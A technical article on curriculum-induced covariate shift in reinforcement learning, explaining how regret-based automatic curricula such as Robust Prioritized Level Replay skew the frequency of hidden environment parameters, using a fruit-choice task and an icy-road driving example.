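# Curriculum-induced covariate shift under hidden environment parameters

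## How automatic curricula choose training environments

Curriculum-induced covariate shift (CICS) is a problem in reinforcement learning that can arise whenever software, instead of a person or a fixed random draw, chooses the simulated environments an agent trains in. An automatic curriculum favours environments that suit the agent's current abilities. This usually speeds up learning, but it also changes how often particular conditions occur. If the agent cannot observe one of those conditions, it has to act on how likely the condition is. It learns that likelihood from the curriculum's environments, where the condition may be more or less common than it is where people will use the agent.

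*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the problem with what is now the usual example, a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. The car cannot detect the ice in advance. A curriculum that selects difficult roads may expose the car to far more ice than it will ever meet in use, and the car then learns to drive slowly even in fair weather. A curriculum can also make the car too bold by including too little ice. In the racing simulator that Jiang and colleagues built to test the idea, the curriculum included less ice than plain random sampling did.

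### Agents, levels and teachers

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step t, it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward rₜ. Its policy π maps what it has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total discounted reward of an episode, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V is the expected return from a given situation if the agent keeps to its policy; in practice, a neural network estimates it. Most real tasks are only partially observable. As Samvelyan (2024) notes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, nobody can supply a car with complete, up-to-the-second information about a whole city, so the car must rely on its cameras and sensors. A good policy for such a task uses the history τ, everything the agent has observed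 and done so far in the episode. For example, a car that has just skidded twice has reason to slow down, even if its camera shows the same stretch of road as before.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes one environment, and a curriculum needs many. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore defined the underspecified POMDP:

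M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

Here A, O and S are the sets of actions, observations and states, I determines what the agent observes in each state, and R gives the reward. The added element is Θ, the set of free parameters, which are the features the simulator's designer leaves open, such as the walls of a maze or the friction of a road surface. The transition function T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S) gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state, the action and the parameter values. Assigning a value to every free parameter produces a level, written θ.

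The agent does not receive θ directly in this model. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that the model's purpose was to study how agents handle unknown levels without further training. Some of θ may still be visible. On the icy race track, the camera shows the layout of the bends but not which tiles have ice, so the ice is a hidden parameter, written θ′.

Unsupervised environment design is Dennis and colleagues' name for the task of turning an underspecified environment into a useful stream of levels. The literature treats it as a game between a teacher, which proposes levels, and a student, the agent in training. The teacher can be a learning system or, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) points out, a procedure for scoring, replaying or mutating levels. The curriculum is adaptive because the mix of levels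 depends on how the agent is doing.

Domain randomization (DR) draws every level from one fixed distribution. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value. DR wastes training on levels the agent has already mastered, and it may almost never produce the rare levels the agent would learn most from. But if its fixed distribution is the true distribution P̄, the agent trains with the correct probabilities from the start. Many DR set-ups draw parameters uniformly, which may not match P̄. In the black-ice simulator, the true distribution puts ice on one tile in sixteen on average, but drawing the ice rate uniformly between 0 and 1 would put it on half of them, even without an adaptive curriculum.

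### Why teachers maximise regret

A teacher needs some measure of which levels are worth training on. Low return is an obvious candidate, and earlier adversarial methods used it. Its weakness is that the easiest way to produce a low return is to build an impossible level. A teacher that places walls in a maze can simply seal off the goal, and the agent then fails whatever it does and learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues proposed regret instead:

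regret(π, θ) = J_θ(π*) − J_θ(π)

J_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level. Regret, J_θ(π*) − J_θ(π), is positive only on levels where the agent could do better. It is zero in the sealed maze, where the best policy does no better than the agent, so the teacher gets no reward for proposing that maze. It is also zero on levels the agent already plays perfectly.

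Jiang illustrates the idea with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The figures are profits in dollars.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 200 |

A small order on a hot day earns 150 dollars when 750 was possible, so its regret is 600. The medium order earns the most on average if the three kinds of weather are equally likely, but the large order has the smallest worst-case regret. If only one day in ten is hot and the rest are split equally between cold and warm, the medium order averages 365 dollars and the large one 255. The regrets stay the same because they don't depend on how likely each kind of weather is, so a vendor who minimises the largest regret still chooses the large order.

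The theory treats training as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and the teacher chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the agent follows a minimax regret policy, one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that, in tasks with a clear line between success and failure, such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so. The proof also requires rewards to vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups. The theorem assumes equilibrium, which actual training may never reach.

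Some teachers rank levels by "learnability" instead of regret when each episode either succeeds or fails. Learnability is s(1 − s), where s is the agent's success rate, so it peaks at levels the agent solves half the time. The curriculum in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) selects for difficulty by widening the range of an environment parameter only when that would lower the policy's estimated value. These methods can also shift the frequency of a hidden condition, because, like regret-based methods, they select environments by how the agent performs in them.

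### Robust Prioritized Level Replay

Computing exact regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent and taking the difference between the two agents' returns. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) needs only one agent. It stores levels that seem useful and replays them. In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues still described PLR as foundational and widely used. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced Robust PLR (PLR⊥), the variant that matters most for CICS.

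1. The algorithm decides at random whether to replay. With probability p it picks a stored level, and otherwise it draws a new one from a level generator.
2. On a new level the agent plays the episode, but its policy does not change. The episode serves only for evaluation.
3. The algorithm computes a score from the episode, as an estimate of the agent's regret on that level.
4. If the store has room, the level goes in, together with its score and the current episode number. If the store is full, the algorithm finds the stored level with the lowest probability of replay and replaces it if the new level scores higher.
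5. On a replayed level the agent plays and does update its policy. The algorithm then scores the level afresh.

Jiang and colleagues used two scores. Both start from V, the agent's own prediction of its return. The first, positive value loss, collects the cases in which play turned out better than predicted:

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

T is the length of the episode, δₖ is the prediction error at step k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors receive. The second score, maximum Monte Carlo, is (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)), where R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level so far. Both scores are rough substitutes for regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels.

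The probability of replaying stored level i mixes its score with the age of that score:

P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S(i) = h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Sᵢ is the level's score, and h usually converts it to one over its rank, so the highest-scoring level gets 1, the next ½ and so on. The temperature β controls how strongly the top ranks dominate. In the second part, c is the current episode number and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played the level. This part is included because scores become outdated as the agent changes. The staleness coefficient ρ sets the balance between the two parts.

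If three stored levels rank first, second and third by score, and the agent last played them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, then ρ = 0.3 and β = 1 give replay probabilities of 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. The third level is more likely to be replayed than the second because its score is older. With β = 0.1, the value Jiang chose in early PLR experiments, P_S alone would put about 99.9 per cent of the probability on the first level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues list ρ = 0.3 and β = 1 as defaults for physics tasks, with a store of 4,000 levels and p = 0.5. But their version is ordinary PLR, which also updates the policy on new levels, so its results may not apply to PLR⊥.

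Jiang and colleagues had a theoretical reason for excluding half the episodes from training. They modelled ordinary PLR as a game with two teachers, one that maximises regret and acts with probability p, and one that draws levels at random. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. At p = 0.5 that margin equals the entire range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels removes the random teacher's influence, so the worst-case regret at equilibrium is the best achievable. However, at p = 0.5 the agent makes half as many policy updates as under DR for the same amount of simulation.

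CICS can occur because the algorithm scores and stores whole levels, without separating features the driver can see, such as a difficult bend, from hidden ones, such as a patch of ice. Even if the generator draws every new level from the true distribution P̄, the agent trains only on the levels the algorithm selects, and their parameter values follow a different distribution, the curriculum distribution P.

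### Uncertainty that training cannot remove

A prior is the probability of something before considering any evidence about the case. If a commuter's bus is late one morning in ten, the prior probability of a late bus is 10 per cent. A posterior is the probability after taking evidence into account. Suppose the commuter finds a crowd at the stop, and that crowds form on 80 per cent of late mornings and 20 per cent of punctual ones. The posterior probability that the bus is late is then 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31 per cent. Someone who had learned about buses from a sample in which half the mornings were late would put the probability at 80 per cent after seeing the same crowd, because their prior is wrong even though they know how often crowds form on late and punctual mornings. An agent that trains under a skewed curriculum likewise learns the wrong prior.

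Epistemic uncertainty can be removed with more information. A visitor who does not know when the local bakery opens can find out by going there a few times. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much experience one has. Even a lifelong card player does not know which card is on top of a freshly shuffled pack. Jiang and colleagues use "aleatoric" for aspects of an environment that stay uncertain "even in the limit of infinite experiential data".

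Uncertainty about how the car responds to steering in a skid is epistemic, because practice resolves it, while uncertainty about whether the next tile has ice is aleatoric. This classification depends on the history. Once the car's wheels have slipped on a tile, that tile's ice is no longer in doubt, but the tiles ahead remain as uncertain as before, or nearly so. A parameter can also count as aleatoric because finding out its value is impractical, as when a driver could get out and test every metre of road but never would. As long as the curriculum includes every possible value, a shifted training distribution can change the best action only for parameters that are still uncertain in this aleatoric sense.

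### Covariate shift and the origin of the term

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict an output from inputs, called covariates in statistics. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes covariate shift as a difference between the distribution of the training inputs and that of new inputs. For example, a model that learned house prices from city flats might now have to value farmhouses. In the standard definition, the relation between input and correct output stays the same, and only the distribution of inputs changes.

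In the curriculum version, environment parameters take the place of the inputs, and the training method causes the shift by choosing some levels over others. The house-price model's input shows that a house is a farmhouse, whereas the driver cannot observe the parameter whose frequency has changed. Jiang and colleagues class CICS as a form of sample-selection bias, the error that comes from drawing conclusions from cases that were not selected at random. They left open whether it also affects curricula in supervised learning, since curricula had generally had less effect there.

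The term "curriculum-induced covariate shift" dates from 2021, when Jiang, Dennis and colleagues presented the problem in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty in Unsupervised Environment Design* at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. The full paper, with a nearly identical title, followed at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Obando-Ceron and colleagues have since used a similar phrase, "curriculum-induced distribution shift", for a different problem, in which the mix of levels keeps changing during training and makes the agent's neural network harder to optimise. Fixing this instability would not by itself give the agent the right odds of ice.

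## When a shifted training distribution changes the best policy

An agent can misjudge probabilities and still act correctly. A driver who thinks ice is twice as common as it is may still take every bend at the right speed, if that speed is the same for both frequencies of ice. Anyone checking a curriculum therefore first has to find out whether the shift changes a decision.

Jiang and colleagues call a shift problematic if the best policy under the curriculum distribution P differs from the best policy under the true distribution P̄ after some history τ:

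arg max_π V(π | τ) ≠ arg max_π V̄(π | τ), for some τ

V(π | τ) is the expected return of policy π from history τ onwards if levels occur at the curriculum's rates, and V̄(π | τ) is the same quantity at the true rates. arg max_π gives the policy with the highest value. One history is enough to meet the definition, so a shift can be harmful even if the resulting agent acts correctly almost everywhere.

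The definition compares ideal policies, so researchers can apply it before training anything. It uses P at equilibrium. If training never reaches equilibrium, the mix of levels from the later part of training is probably the best substitute.

### Prior, likelihood and value

The agent does not know which level it is on, so the value of a policy is an average over the levels it might be on:

V̄(π | τ) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | τ) · Ṽ(π | τ, θ)

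Ṽ(π | τ, θ) is the policy's value if the level is θ. Bayes' rule splits the posterior P̄(θ | τ) into a prior and a likelihood:

V̄(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P̄(θ) · P̃(τ | θ) · Ṽ(π | τ, θ)

The prior P̄(θ) is how often the level occurs, and the likelihood P̃(τ | θ) is how probable the history is on that level. Tildes mark quantities that do not depend on how often levels occur. The ∝ omits a divisor that is the same for every policy and so does not affect which one is best. Replacing only P̄(θ) with P(θ) gives V, so the curriculum affects the best decision after a given history only through the prior.

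This also distinguishes CICS from a shift that happens in all reinforcement learning. As Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out, an agent visits different states as its policy changes, even if the distribution of levels stays fixed. That changes how often a particular history occurs, but not the probability of ice given that history.

Now suppose that only one level, θ*, fits the history. Every other term in the sum has a likelihood of zero, and what remains is a constant times Ṽ(π | τ, θ*). Under P the constant is different, but the policies rank in the same order, so the shift is harmless after that history. (Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the likelihood for θ* equals 1. Jiang corrected this in 2023 to "above zero", since a history can be improbable even on the only level that fits it.)

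The argument's second condition is that P and P̄ have the same support, meaning that they give nonzero probability to the same values. If the curriculum never includes θ*, then θ* has zero prior probability and the agent has had no practice on it. Including levels that never occur in reality can also cause trouble, because a history that would identify the level in real use may fit several levels in training.

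Together the two conditions guarantee that a shift is harmless, but they are not necessary. The same action can be best for every hidden value, in which case the odds of those values don't matter. The odds may also shift too little to change which action is best.

### The fruit task

Jiang and colleagues built a small task, Stochastic Fruit Choice, in which one can work all of this out by hand. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent gets no clue which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit.

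Let q be the probability that the apple is correct. Always choosing the apple earns 3q on average, and always choosing the banana earns 10(1 − q). The apple is the better choice only if 3q > 10(1 − q), or q > 10/13 ≈ 0.77. In the task, the true rate is q = 0.7, so always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average and always choosing the apple earns 2.1, even though the apple is correct more than twice as often.

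A curriculum that lowers q from 0.7 to 0.3 changes the training distribution a lot but doesn't change the best policy, because the banana is the better choice at both rates. If the curriculum raises q to 0.8 instead, the agent learns to eat apples and loses 30 per cent of what it could have earned in use. The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it does harm, because harm depends on whether there is a threshold between the true rate and the curriculum's rate.

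Crossing a threshold can also cause only a small loss. If the true rate were 0.76 and the curriculum's rate 0.78, the best choice would change, but the agent would earn 2.28 instead of 2.40. The formal definition treats this case and the previous one alike, so estimating the loss is also useful.

Matching the overall rate is not enough either. Suppose half the training levels have many rooms and half have few, and the apple is correct on 90 per cent of the long levels and 50 per cent of the short ones. The overall rate is 0.7, but the agent can tell a long level from a short one by the time it reaches the fruit, so it learns to eat the apple on long levels. That is a mistake if the real rate is 0.7 on levels of every length. Jiang and colleagues' condition for preventing harm therefore requires the posteriors to match. Given the history τ, the hidden parameters θ′ must have the same distribution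 under P as under P̄, that is, P(θ′ | τ) = P̄(θ′ | τ).

### Adding a sign

The original task has no clue to the correct fruit. Suppose the designer adds a sign in the last room that names the correct fruit 80 per cent of the time, whichever fruit it is. At the true rate, the probability that the apple is correct after an "apple" sign is

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

An agent that trained under a curriculum with q = 0.3 has learned different odds, and for that agent the same calculation gives 0.63.

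| After an "apple" sign | True rate, q = 0.7 | Curriculum, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the apple is correct | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Expected return from the apple | 2.71 | 1.89 |
| Expected return from the banana | 0.97 | 3.68 |
| Better choice | Apple | Banana |

Both agents eat the banana after a "banana" sign, but they make opposite choices otherwise. The agent trained with the curriculum therefore eats the banana every time, ignoring the sign. This is correct during training, where it earns 7.0 on average and following the sign would earn 6.3. In real use, it earns 3.0, while following the sign would earn 4.1.

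The shift from 0.7 to 0.3 was harmless when there was no sign. Partial information makes it harmful, because the best policy at the true rate of 0.7 follows the sign, while the best policy at 0.3 ignores it. The shift from 0.7 to 0.8, which was harmful without the sign, is now harmless, since following the sign is the best policy for any q between 5/11 and 40/43 (about 0.45 and 0.93). A designer who adds or removes a sensor should therefore repeat the whole check.

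A perfect sign removes the conflict. After an "apple" sign, the probability of the apple is 1 whether q was 0.7 or 0.3, so both agents eat the apple.

Goals that the agent can observe are safe for the same reason. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives its goal as an input, such as the position a robot arm has to reach, and some curricula choose which goals to practise. Jiang and colleagues note that CICS does not occur there. The teacher may set distant positions far more often than they come up in use, because the agent never has to guess where it should go. This holds only for the goal, so if the arm also carries an unknown weight and the teacher's choice of goals changes how often the weight is heavy, the weight must be checked separately.

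### Evidence that arrives late or costs too much

Many hidden parameters fall between the noisy sign and the perfect one, in that the agent could eventually identify them. With three independent signs, each right 80 per cent of the time, the agents from the example disagree only if exactly two signs name the apple, which happens on 30 per cent of real levels. With five signs, they disagree on 16 per cent. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for sequence models: the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the training distribution.

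How reassuring this is depends on how long the agent has. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that over a very long horizon, a wrong prior does little damage as long as it gives the truth some probability, however small. Their counterexample is a news website that may get to recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves, so it has little time to correct a bad first guess. A car has even less time to correct its guess if it first meets ice on a sharp bend.

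They also put a limit on the loss for Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the real one. Over H decisions, a wrong prior costs at most

2 · H² · TV · B

TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. B is the largest possible gap in average reward between the best action and the worst. For five decisions and a TV of 0.01, the limit is 0.5B, out of a possible loss of 5B. For a TV of 0.4, the distance between q = 0.7 and q = 0.3, the limit is 20B, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible loss. A similar result holds for partially observable tasks. But the proof relies on actions that change gradually with the posterior, and an agent that always takes the best action can switch abruptly at a threshold, so the formula does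 not directly apply to such an agent.

A parameter can also stay uncertain because the agent would have to give up reward to learn it, as with the driver who never gets out to test the road. In the fruit task, suppose the sign is perfectly accurate but stands in a side room, and the detour reduces the return by 1.5. At the true rate, reading the sign raises the expected return from 3.0 to 5.1 before the detour is counted, so the detour is worth making. At the curriculum's rate of q = 0.3, reading the sign raises the return from 7.0 to 7.9, and this gain of 0.9 is too small to justify the detour. The agent trained on the curriculum therefore learns to walk past the side room and eat the banana. A parameter counts as safe only if a good agent would find out its value before acting on it, under both the curriculum's rates and the true ones.

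Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) state in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that a history can reveal the environment only if different parameter values produce different observations and the agent takes the informative actions often enough. Either requirement can fail even in a simulator that seems to provide plenty of information. For example, a car's wheel sensors may be able to record every slip, but there are no slips to record if the car never brakes before the bend.

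Sometimes the designer can measure hidden parameters so that the agent has less to infer. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different physical dynamics may behave conservatively even on the standard robot. For precise tasks, it recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical and randomising only around what remains unknown. If the designer measures the robot's friction, for example, the agent has less to guess, which leaves less room for a curriculum to distort its guesses.

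### Why more memory or training does not help

The formula suggests that neither a larger memory nor a longer training run would correct the agent's wrong odds. Memory helps an agent keep and combine evidence, which enters through the likelihood, but the error is in the prior. More training under the same curriculum brings the agent closer to the best policy for that curriculum, which is the wrong policy.

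Experiments on simple tasks support this. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. They drew the hidden parameters of each 20-step episode from a known prior, so that they could calculate the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return given that prior and the evidence so far. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from this policy. Separate training runs differed at first, then converged on the same behaviour. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), which provides the theory behind the experiment, explains that training minimises the average loss over sampled tasks. That average depends on the prior from which the tasks are drawn, so a curriculum that chooses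 the tasks also sets the prior.

Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with a computable best policy, and they caution that in harder tasks training may not reach it. Newer evidence suggests that it often does not, even in simple tasks. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that choose actions based on a record of earlier actions and rewards. In these tasks, the order of the record should not matter to a Bayesian agent, just as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads are the same evidence about a coin. The order did matter to the transformers, including those that earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling. So the posteriors in the fruit example indicate which way an agent will err, but a real agent's choices may not match them exactly. Departures from Bayes' rule don't protect an agent against CICS, since nothing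 pushes them towards the true distribution.

### Bayes-adaptive training

Some methods train agents to handle uncertainty about their environment. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which transitions and rewards depend on unknown variables with a prior over them. The agent updates its belief about those variables as it acts, and it may give up some reward now to learn something useful for later. Computing the best policy exactly is usually too hard. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes practical approximations, including recurrent networks whose internal state can in principle encode the belief. It adds that these networks may struggle when exploring requires a long stretch of behaviour unlike the behaviour that earns reward, such as a detour to a side room.

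A Bayes-adaptive agent gets its prior from its training tasks, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a curriculum that biases those tasks also biases the agent's later estimates. Work on such agents often sets this issue aside. Elmoznino and colleagues, for instance, define the prior as the training distribution and treat any mismatch with the tasks met in use as a separate source of bias. In the fruit task with the costly sign, even a perfect Bayes-adaptive agent skips the side room if it was trained on the q = 0.3 curriculum.

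*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes the same limitation in models that make predictions from examples, where the prior is "baked into model weights" and changing it requires further training. Zhu and colleagues instead train a model across many different priors and, before each new task, show it 20 small datasets from tasks with the same prior as the new one. On regression problems, the model's predictions then closely matched those of a Bayesian method with the same information. For the fruit task, one could similarly train at many values of q and show the agent the correct fruit on a sample of real levels before it plays. The agent would then estimate q from that sample instead of absorbing it in training. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only prediction, and an agent under an adaptive curriculum would also need real samples that the teacher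 had not selected.

### Checklist

1. List every parameter whose frequency the teacher can change, including those it changes only by preferring certain levels. Mark the ones the agent cannot observe before it has to act on them. A diagram of which parameters influence which observations helps here.
2. Cross off any hidden parameter that would not change the best action even if the agent knew its value.
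3. Check that the curriculum includes every value that occurs in real use, and look for values that occur only in the curriculum.
4. For the rest, find the histories after which the agent must act while still unsure. Work out the posterior at the true rates and at the curriculum's rates, and compare the best actions. If the decision is simple enough, calculate the threshold and see which side of it each rate falls on.
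5. Wherever the agent can pay for information, with time or with reward, compare what the information is worth at both sets of rates.
6. If a best action differs, estimate the loss at the true rates and multiply it by how often the history occurs in use.

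## Why a regret-seeking teacher skews hidden parameters

A teacher that selects levels by regret ignores how often apples or ice occur in real use. In theory, the game between teacher and agent settles at the odds that make the agent's choice hardest. In practice, the teacher uses estimates of regret, which depend on luck as well as on the agent's mistakes. Some levels also keep high regret however well the agent plays, and these can crowd out the others.

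Training logs can show which of these is happening only if they include the hidden parameter values of every level, which the simulator has even though the agent does not. For PLR⊥, the log should also mark each level as new or replayed. New levels come directly from the generator, so they show how common a condition was before selection, and replayed levels show how common it was afterwards.

### The fruit game at equilibrium

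In the fruit task, a correct apple gives a reward of 3, a correct banana gives a reward of 10, and the agent cannot tell which fruit is correct. Suppose the agent can already get through the doors, so that only the choice of fruit matters. The best policy for each level eats the correct fruit. An agent that cannot tell which fruit is correct cannot do this in both apple and banana levels, so part of its regret comes from missing information and would remain even if it played as well as possible without that information.

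If the agent eats the apple with probability a, its regret is 3(1 − a) on apple levels and 10a on banana levels. Raising a lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

3(1 − a) = 10a, which gives a = 3/13 ≈ 0.23

The minimax regret policy has a regret of 30/13, or about 2.31, on both kinds of level. It eats the banana about three times in four because missing a banana causes more regret than missing an apple.

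The game is in equilibrium only when q, the share of apple levels, is 10/13 ≈ 0.77. If q is higher, the agent earns most by always eating the apple, but every banana level then has a regret of 10, so the teacher switches to banana levels. If q is lower, the agent earns most by always eating the banana, so the teacher switches to apple levels, where the regret is 3.

This calculation does not use the true rate, so the teacher settles at 0.77 whether the apple is correct on 5 per cent of real levels or on 95 per cent. For other rewards R_A and R_B, the settling point is R_B / (R_A + R_B), so if both fruits gave the same reward, half the training levels would be apple levels.

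| True q | Always apple | Always banana | Minimax regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 7.00 | 5.59 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| 0.77 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

At a true rate of 0.95, the minimax regret policy earns an average return of about 1.04, while an agent that knew the rate would always eat the apple and average 2.85. At 0.7, the rate in the original task, the policy averages only 0.21 less than an agent that knew the rate.

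A better sensor changes where the teacher settles. With a sign that names the correct fruit 80 per cent of the time, the same reasoning gives an apple share of q = 5/11 ≈ 0.45. At equilibrium, the agent always eats the banana after a "banana" sign and eats the apple about 68 per cent of the time after an "apple" sign. The teacher therefore moves the share of apple levels below the true rate of 0.7, whereas without the sign it moves the share above that rate. In both cases it settles at a threshold where the agent's best choice changes, so a designer who has worked out the thresholds for a task has a short list of rates at which the teacher may settle.

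### Least favourable priors

The teacher reaches the odds that statistical decision theory calls the least favourable prior. This is the prior that leaves the most average regret when the decision-maker knows it and responds to it as well as possible. In the fruit task without a sign, the remaining regret is the smaller of 3q (from always eating the banana) and 10(1 − q) (from always eating the apple). It peaks at 30/13, when q = 10/13. A minimax regret policy is a best response to the least favourable prior, so an agent that reaches equilibrium acts as if the world had these worst-case odds.

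This can be sensible when nobody knows the true probabilities. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, relate the method to "decisions under ignorance", in which the decision-maker knows the possible states of the world and the outcome of each action but not the probabilities. Someone who doesn't know q could face an average regret of 10 by always eating the apple, or 3 by always eating the banana. The minimax regret policy has an average regret of 30/13 at every value of q. It is also the best policy when regret is measured against someone who knows q but not the correct fruit on each level, because the worst cases are still q = 0 and q = 1.

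The case for minimax regret weakens quickly if the designer knows even a little about the real rate. If the designer is sure that it lies above 0.8, always eating the apple is the best policy across that whole range. Minimax regret over individual levels does not use this knowledge, because it depends only on which levels are possible, and banana levels still are. It suits a designer who cannot put even rough limits on the odds, or who expects them to change unpredictably after training, but a car maker with years of weather records would be discarding useful data by using it.

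### What happens before equilibrium

In practice, training may cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. While the agent eats bananas, the apple levels have all the regret, so the teacher replays those until the agent switches to apples. Then the banana levels have all the regret. The agent and the store of levels both respond with a delay, so each correction can overshoot. Jiang and colleagues observed large swings of this kind in the share of apple levels under PLR⊥, and they blame the swings for the agent's failure to settle on one fruit. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that PLR is not guaranteed to converge.

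Because of these swings, the equilibrium is also a poor predictor of the damage in a given run. According to the calculation above, the loss should grow as the true rate moves away from 10/13, from 0.21 at q = 0.7 to 0.81 at q = 0.5 and 1.41 at q = 0.3. Jiang and colleagues tested those three rates and found the opposite, with the most damage near 10/13 and less further away. Their explanation is that near the threshold a small shift is enough to reverse the best choice, so the curriculum can flip it repeatedly. Further away, the curriculum has to distort the mix much more before the best choice changes. For a training run of limited length, the distance between the true rate and the nearest threshold is probably a better predictor of damage than the equilibrium loss.

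Plotting the share of apple levels among replayed levels alongside the agent's choices of fruit can reveal this pattern in a log. If the game is driving the shift, the two curves follow each other with a lag, or the share settles near a threshold. Regret on both kinds of level then evens out and stops falling. The plot needs short time windows because averages can hide the swings. For example, a share that alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.7, which is the true rate.

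### Scores that react to luck

So far we have assumed that the teacher knows the exact regret. PLR⊥ has to estimate it from the agent's prediction errors, which can occur because the agent has not learned the level yet or because the level depends on something the agent cannot predict. Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay*, warn that value-loss scores do not separate these two causes.

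Their example is a long corridor where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is out of sight at one end. The best plan is to check one end and, if the goal isn't there, walk back to the other. An agent that does this perfectly still cannot predict its return at the start. If the goal is at the first end it checks, the return is higher than predicted, and otherwise it is lower. The error never disappears, so the teacher may keep replaying corridors the agent has already mastered and neglect levels where it could still improve. Random rewards have the same effect, and the score can rise without limit as the rewards become more variable.

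In the fruit task, we can work out which way such errors push the curriculum. An agent that always eats the banana in training, where q = 0.7, correctly predicts an average return of 3. We assume that it has solved every stored level at least once, and we look only at the moment of eating.

| Score | Apple level | Banana level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 3 | 0 |
| Absolute value loss | 3 | 7 |
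| Positive value loss | 0 | 7 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 | 7 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 3 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 |

Absolute value loss, the original PLR score, counts the agent's prediction errors in both directions. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the agent did better than predicted, and maximum Monte Carlo compares the agent's best past return on the level with its prediction. All three scores are highest on banana levels, where this agent already makes the right choice, whereas exact regret is highest on apple levels. A teacher that uses an estimate can therefore skew a hidden parameter in the opposite direction from one that uses exact regret.

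The effect of positive value loss also fades slowly. As banana levels become more common, the agent predicts a higher return, so success exceeds its prediction by less. But this gap on banana levels falls from 7 to 1 only once nine in ten training levels are banana levels. The example is simplified, since a real agent keeps exploring and its predictions are never exact, and it covers only one of several forces. It does fit the black-ice experiment. Drives tend to go better than predicted on dry tracks, and PLR⊥ showed its driver too little ice. Jiang and colleagues give the related explanation that dry tracks offer higher returns and regret grows with the size of the possible returns.

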